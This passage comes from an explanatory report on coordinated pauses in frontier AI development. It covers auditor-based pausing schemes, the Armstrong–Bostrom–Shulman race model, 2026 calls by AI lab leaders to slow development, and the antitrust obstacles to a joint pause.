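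3. The other developers hear about the failure. They also stop developing and deploying similar models, and publish no related research.
4. During the pause, researchers study the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume work only if they reach certain safety thresholds.

B has to deal with the danger before it resumes, so A's wait is less likely to be wasted than in the running example. A also has reason to suspect that its own similar models have the same capability.

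However, the scheme gives B a reason to hide a failure, since a failure stops B's own work. B loses less by admitting a failure than it would by pausing alone, because its rivals stop too. A company that has fallen far behind might welcome a failure if it halted stronger rivals. A will be tempted to argue that its models aren't "similar" to B's, so the companies would need to agree beforehand on what counts as similar.

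Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in what makes a developer pause and so in what A has to know about the other developers.

| Version | What makes a developer pause | What A must be sure of |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | That it will hear of any failure, and that the pressure will stop its rivals too |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the developers | That each rival had its models tested, reported any failure, and will keep to the contract |
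| Mutual auditor | Each developer's separate contract with the same auditor | That its rivals signed similar contracts, and that the auditor tests all their models and notifies everyone |
| Pausing requirements | A law or regulation | That the authorities will detect and punish violations |

Under the pausing agreement, an outside evaluator runs the tests, but the developers notify each other. The bad news therefore passes through the company with the most reason to delay it. A mutual auditor removes this weakness by notifying the others itself. It may also need to reveal less, because A only has to know that some rival's model failed, not whose it was or why. (If there are only two developers, A will know whose.)

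Separate contracts create a different problem, because A doesn't know what B signed. The auditor could solve this by publishing its standard terms and a list of every company that has accepted them. When a model fails, the auditor could send all the companies the same notice, naming the day the pause begins. The companies would then have something close to the public report in the assurance game, and would not need to exchange confirmations.

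Larger groups need more reliable members. Suppose a pause is worthwhile only if everyone joins, each company is independently 90 per cent likely to obey a notice, and developer A will pause only if it is at least 60 per cent confident that all the others will. With four developers, the probability that the other three will all stop is about 73 per cent, so A pauses. With six, the probability that the other five will all stop is about 59 per cent, so A does not pause.

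A also has to know whether its rivals have really stopped, and whether they have started again. In the model in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster relative to their profits would prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop. When they can't monitor each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each holds out in the hope that others will stop first. To solve this problem, an auditor would have to report failed tests and also, throughout the pause, whether each company was keeping to it.

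### Pledges that depend on rivals

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against technological threats to human survival, called on all laboratories to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no laboratory paused. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) argues that this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

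Anthropic addressed that difficulty in an essay, which Felstead discusses, on AI systems that design their own successors. The company expected that, with systems in place to verify compliance, it would slow down or pause temporarily if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". It wanted several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. It added that a credible pause requires specifying "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

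No certificate available in late 2026 could show that these conditions had been met. METR's access at Anthropic might be enough to confirm that Anthropic had stopped, but at OpenAI METR is examining only the largest reinforcement learning run, so it could miss another run that continued. Cryptographic proofs can show which model produced an answer, but not that a company has no other model in training. The agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI announced that autumn also provide no way to verify a pause by developers in other countries.

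Anthropic's wording also leaves some doubt, because it described what the company expected to do without binding it to do so. And if every company waits for verified pauses elsewhere before pausing, none will pause, much as two companies may never disclose their results if each insists on seeing the other's first. A common start date would avoid this, provided that each company could check soon afterwards that the others had paused.

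OpenAI's Charter contains an older conditional pledge to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does. The Charter says a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Felstead points out that it doesn't define such a project or explain when one would be close enough. An evaluator would therefore have no test to run and couldn't certify to a rival that OpenAI was now obliged to stop competing.

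A policy can also allow a company to become less careful if its rivals do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework said OpenAI might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. Under such a rule, evidence that one developer's safeguards had failed could give another grounds to relax its own.

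### The calls to slow down in 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, Sam Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) adds that some OpenAI researchers went further and signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". One of them, Leo Gao, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said survival required a coordinated slowdown.

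Dario Amodei's call followed on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. He was not asking them to stop training. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time well. He proposed three steps:

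- Each leading company gives embedded evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it follows its stated practices.
- Leading companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

A limit on the rate of progress would be harder to certify than a complete stop. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was so uncertain that METR could not have told whether Anthropic was keeping to a limit of twice the earlier rate, if developers had agreed on one. Developers could instead limit something easier to count, such as the computing power they use for training. But if AI is now making research more efficient, as METR's findings suggest, progress could speed up even if developers kept to that limit.

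Amodei's third step also conflicts with his aim of keeping the United States and its allies ahead of China. He argued that a slowdown must not let China overtake them, and he supported restrictions on its access to advanced chips. A Chinese developer might reasonably see this as an attempt to hold it back while American companies kept their lead. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes *China Daily*, a state newspaper, which described the plan as a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. A certificate can show a Chinese company that its American rivals have slowed down, but not that they will treat it fairly if it slows down too.

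In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for new laws and described what Anthropic had already done voluntarily to follow them. Amodei presents the principles as a minimum, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. thezvi objects that Anthropic's strategy of leading by example also means racing towards superintelligence, which encourages others to race. Rivals who share this view may doubt that Anthropic would give up its lead even after a verified pause elsewhere.

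### When information makes a race more dangerous

A joint pause needs information, but information can also make a race more dangerous, as *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) showed with a simple model.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so taking more precautions makes a team less likely to win. The larger μ is, the more capability matters compared with skipping precautions. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

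A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team builds a safe AI, where *e* measures enmity. A team doesn't mind which team builds a safe AI if *e* = 0, and a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Armstrong and colleagues work out how much safety teams choose in equilibrium when they know different things:

- **No team knows any capability, including its own.** By reducing *s* by a small amount ε, a team raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth *se*, so the gain is ε*se*/μ. Against this, the team has a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, in which case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*).
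- **Each team knows only its own capability, *x*.** Weaker teams take more risks to catch up, and the same kind of calculation gives *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1).
- **Every team knows every capability.** What matters is the leader's advantage, Δ, over the next team. That team can overtake by setting its safety slightly below *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). The leader must therefore keep *s* down to Δ/*e* to stop the other team from trying.

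If a formula gives a number above 1, the team takes full precautions. For two teams with *e* = 1, the paper's formulas give the following risks of disaster.

| Importance of capability (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

In every row of the table, risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor each other's. When teams know only their own capabilities, the winner takes a large risk only if every team is weak. When they also know each other's, even two very strong teams will take large risks if their capabilities are close.

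Sharing information is sometimes safer than keeping it private. If *e* and μ are both 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 67 per cent when both teams know both capabilities. The risk is lowest, at 50 per cent, when neither team knows either capability. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy may make it harder to build trust, and so to reach an agreement that would end the race.

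### News about capability and news about safety

These results concern news about capability. The model includes no safety tests, and its teams can't make conditional pledges, so it doesn't show that A and B would be worse off if they learned that both had passed a safety test.

The model suggests a reason to be careful about news of a rival's precautions. Suppose *e* is 1, so A would get nothing if B won, and A knows that B is ahead by 0.2. If A also learned that B had committed to a safety level of 0.5, A could win with a safety level just below 0.3. A would then have almost a 30 per cent chance of building a safe AI, but the total risk of disaster would rise from 50 to about 70 per cent. A can gain this way because precautions slow a developer down in the model. A certificate that B's existing AI model is safe need not reveal that B has slowed down.

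In practice, one test often provides both kinds of news. If B's model passes a safety test for the ability to automate AI research, A may learn that B is behind. If it fails, A learns that the model may be dangerous and that B is a stronger competitor. A pass-or-fail certificate would reveal less about capability than an exact score. A certificate that B's safeguards held up could reveal even less, if it didn't also describe how strong the model was.

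News that a technology is achievable can matter as much as news about who is ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states deciding whether to race to superintelligence. Certainty that superintelligence is possible encourages them to race. Moderate uncertainty makes a pause rational in more cases, because neither state can be sure it could win. A mutual pause is also easier to sustain when the winner would gain a smaller advantage. In this model, a report of rapid progress could increase the danger even if it didn't identify a company.

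In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe development and a faster, riskier kind, in three treatments with different maximum risks. Their unsafe choices depended on how the race was going, rather than on the level of risk or their own attitudes to risk. The participants had much less to lose than an AI company does, but the result is a reason to keep rankings out of safety certificates, because a company that learns it is behind may take more risks, even if it also learns that those risks are high.

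Information about who is breaking the rules can have the opposite effect. In the prisoner's dilemma where going ahead alone pays 5, suppose an auditor catches a cheat with probability *f* and takes away the whole gain. Going ahead alone is now worth 5(1 − *f*) on average. If *f* is below 0.6, this still exceeds the 2 each company gets from a joint pause, so both go ahead. If *f* is 0.8, it is worth 1, and each company should hold back if it is at least 75 per cent confident in the other. An auditor that only publicised the cheating would not change the payoffs in this way.

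### When a joint pause may be illegal

Competition law could also prevent a pause that both companies want. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts judge most of these agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But courts normally treat some kinds, including agreements between competitors to limit output, as illegal "per se", whatever the companies' reasons. A joint pause could look like an agreement to limit output.

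Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks courts might treat a monitored pause in AI more charitably, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never dealt with the companies. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

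Fear of litigation alone can prevent a joint pause. Suppose each company expects a joint pause to cost it 1 in legal expenses and damages. Its payoff from pausing together in the assurance game then falls from 2 to 1, and the confidence it needs to join rises from 60 to 75 per cent. If the expected cost is 2 or more, no certificate can make joining worthwhile.

The legal risk differs among the four versions of coordinated pausing. Truly voluntary pausing raises little concern, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement. A pausing agreement carries a considerable risk of being illegal per se. Felstead considers a mutual auditor easier to defend, especially if its tests are objective and leave no room for discretion. But one company's failed test would still restrict another's output, so having each company sign a separate contract with the auditor might not be enough to avoid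 liability. If the law required the pause, companies would not break competition law by obeying.

Companies can test each other's models or report incidents with much less antitrust risk. Felstead thinks such work is unlikely to raise serious concerns unless the companies also exchange sensitive commercial information, such as planned prices or release dates. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* similarly treats information about a particular threat or weakness as relatively safe to share, and discussions of models' capabilities, training investment, release dates or the pace of development as riskier. B's result on a dangerous-capability test could fall into either category, since it may also reveal how good B's next product will be.

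An independent evaluator could reduce this risk by keeping the detailed results private and publishing only what the other developers need. The central difficulty would remain, because whatever makes a joint pause credible also helps to prove that an agreement exists. A and B want common knowledge that each will stop if the other does, which is much the same thing a plaintiff would want to show.

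### The lawsuit and the official response

On 18 September, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini made that argument in a lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, filed in a federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. According to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they claim that the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of the subscriptions. Their main evidence is that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. They also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several laboratories mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

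The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation. The case may therefore depend on whether public statements of support amount to an agreement. Courts have refused to treat competitors' unspoken coordination as a violation by itself, which should help the companies. Signed conditional pledges would be harder to defend on that ground.

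Amodei had expected legal trouble and said the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been doing for several weeks. These positions are compatible if Amodei also wanted to discuss the pace of development. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

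Officials were sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies seeking both regulation and an exemption, because together these could protect them from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law already left room for safety work and offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. The EU's antitrust chief argued that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

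The companies had little official guidance to rely on. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations* reports that in February 2026 the agencies asked for public comments on a replacement, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that they were still working on it in July. Even the old guidelines would probably not have protected the leading developers, since one of their "safety zones" covered only companies with a combined market share of 20 per cent or less.

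Most of the antitrust experts featured in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (17 November 2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought guidance would help. One warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that harm competition.

### Ways to reduce the legal risk

Developers could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a particular plan. It can decline to answer, and it can change its mind later. A favourable letter also wouldn't stop state authorities or private plaintiffs from suing.

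The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers more protection for joint research and for organisations that set standards. It guarantees that courts will judge this work under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government can limit damages to the actual loss. Felstead thinks the Act would probably cover the joint design of safety tests but might not cover a pause, because it excludes agreements that restrict output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* also describes the existing protections as partial. Felstead suggests amending the Act to allow temporary, reviewable pauses triggered by specific safety findings.

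Congress could also create an antitrust exemption for sharing information about dangerous models, as it did for cybersecurity threats in 2015. The Law Reform Institute has drafted such an exemption. It would help an evaluator tell one developer that another had failed a safety evaluation, but the two developers might still need separate protection for an agreement to stop.

A law that required developers to pause after failing a specified test would solve more of the problem. The companies would not need to agree on anything, and penalties could make going ahead less attractive. Felstead also mentions that the Defense Production Act already lets companies make voluntary agreements that serve national defence, with the president's approval, and may give them a defence against antitrust claims. The government would have to decide that an AI pause qualified.

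Without such support, A and B would face the least legal risk if an evaluator published their results and each company then decided for itself whether to pause. They could not promise each other anything, so A would have to judge from B's public record and incentives whether B would pause. The evaluator could help by continuing to publish whether each company was still training.
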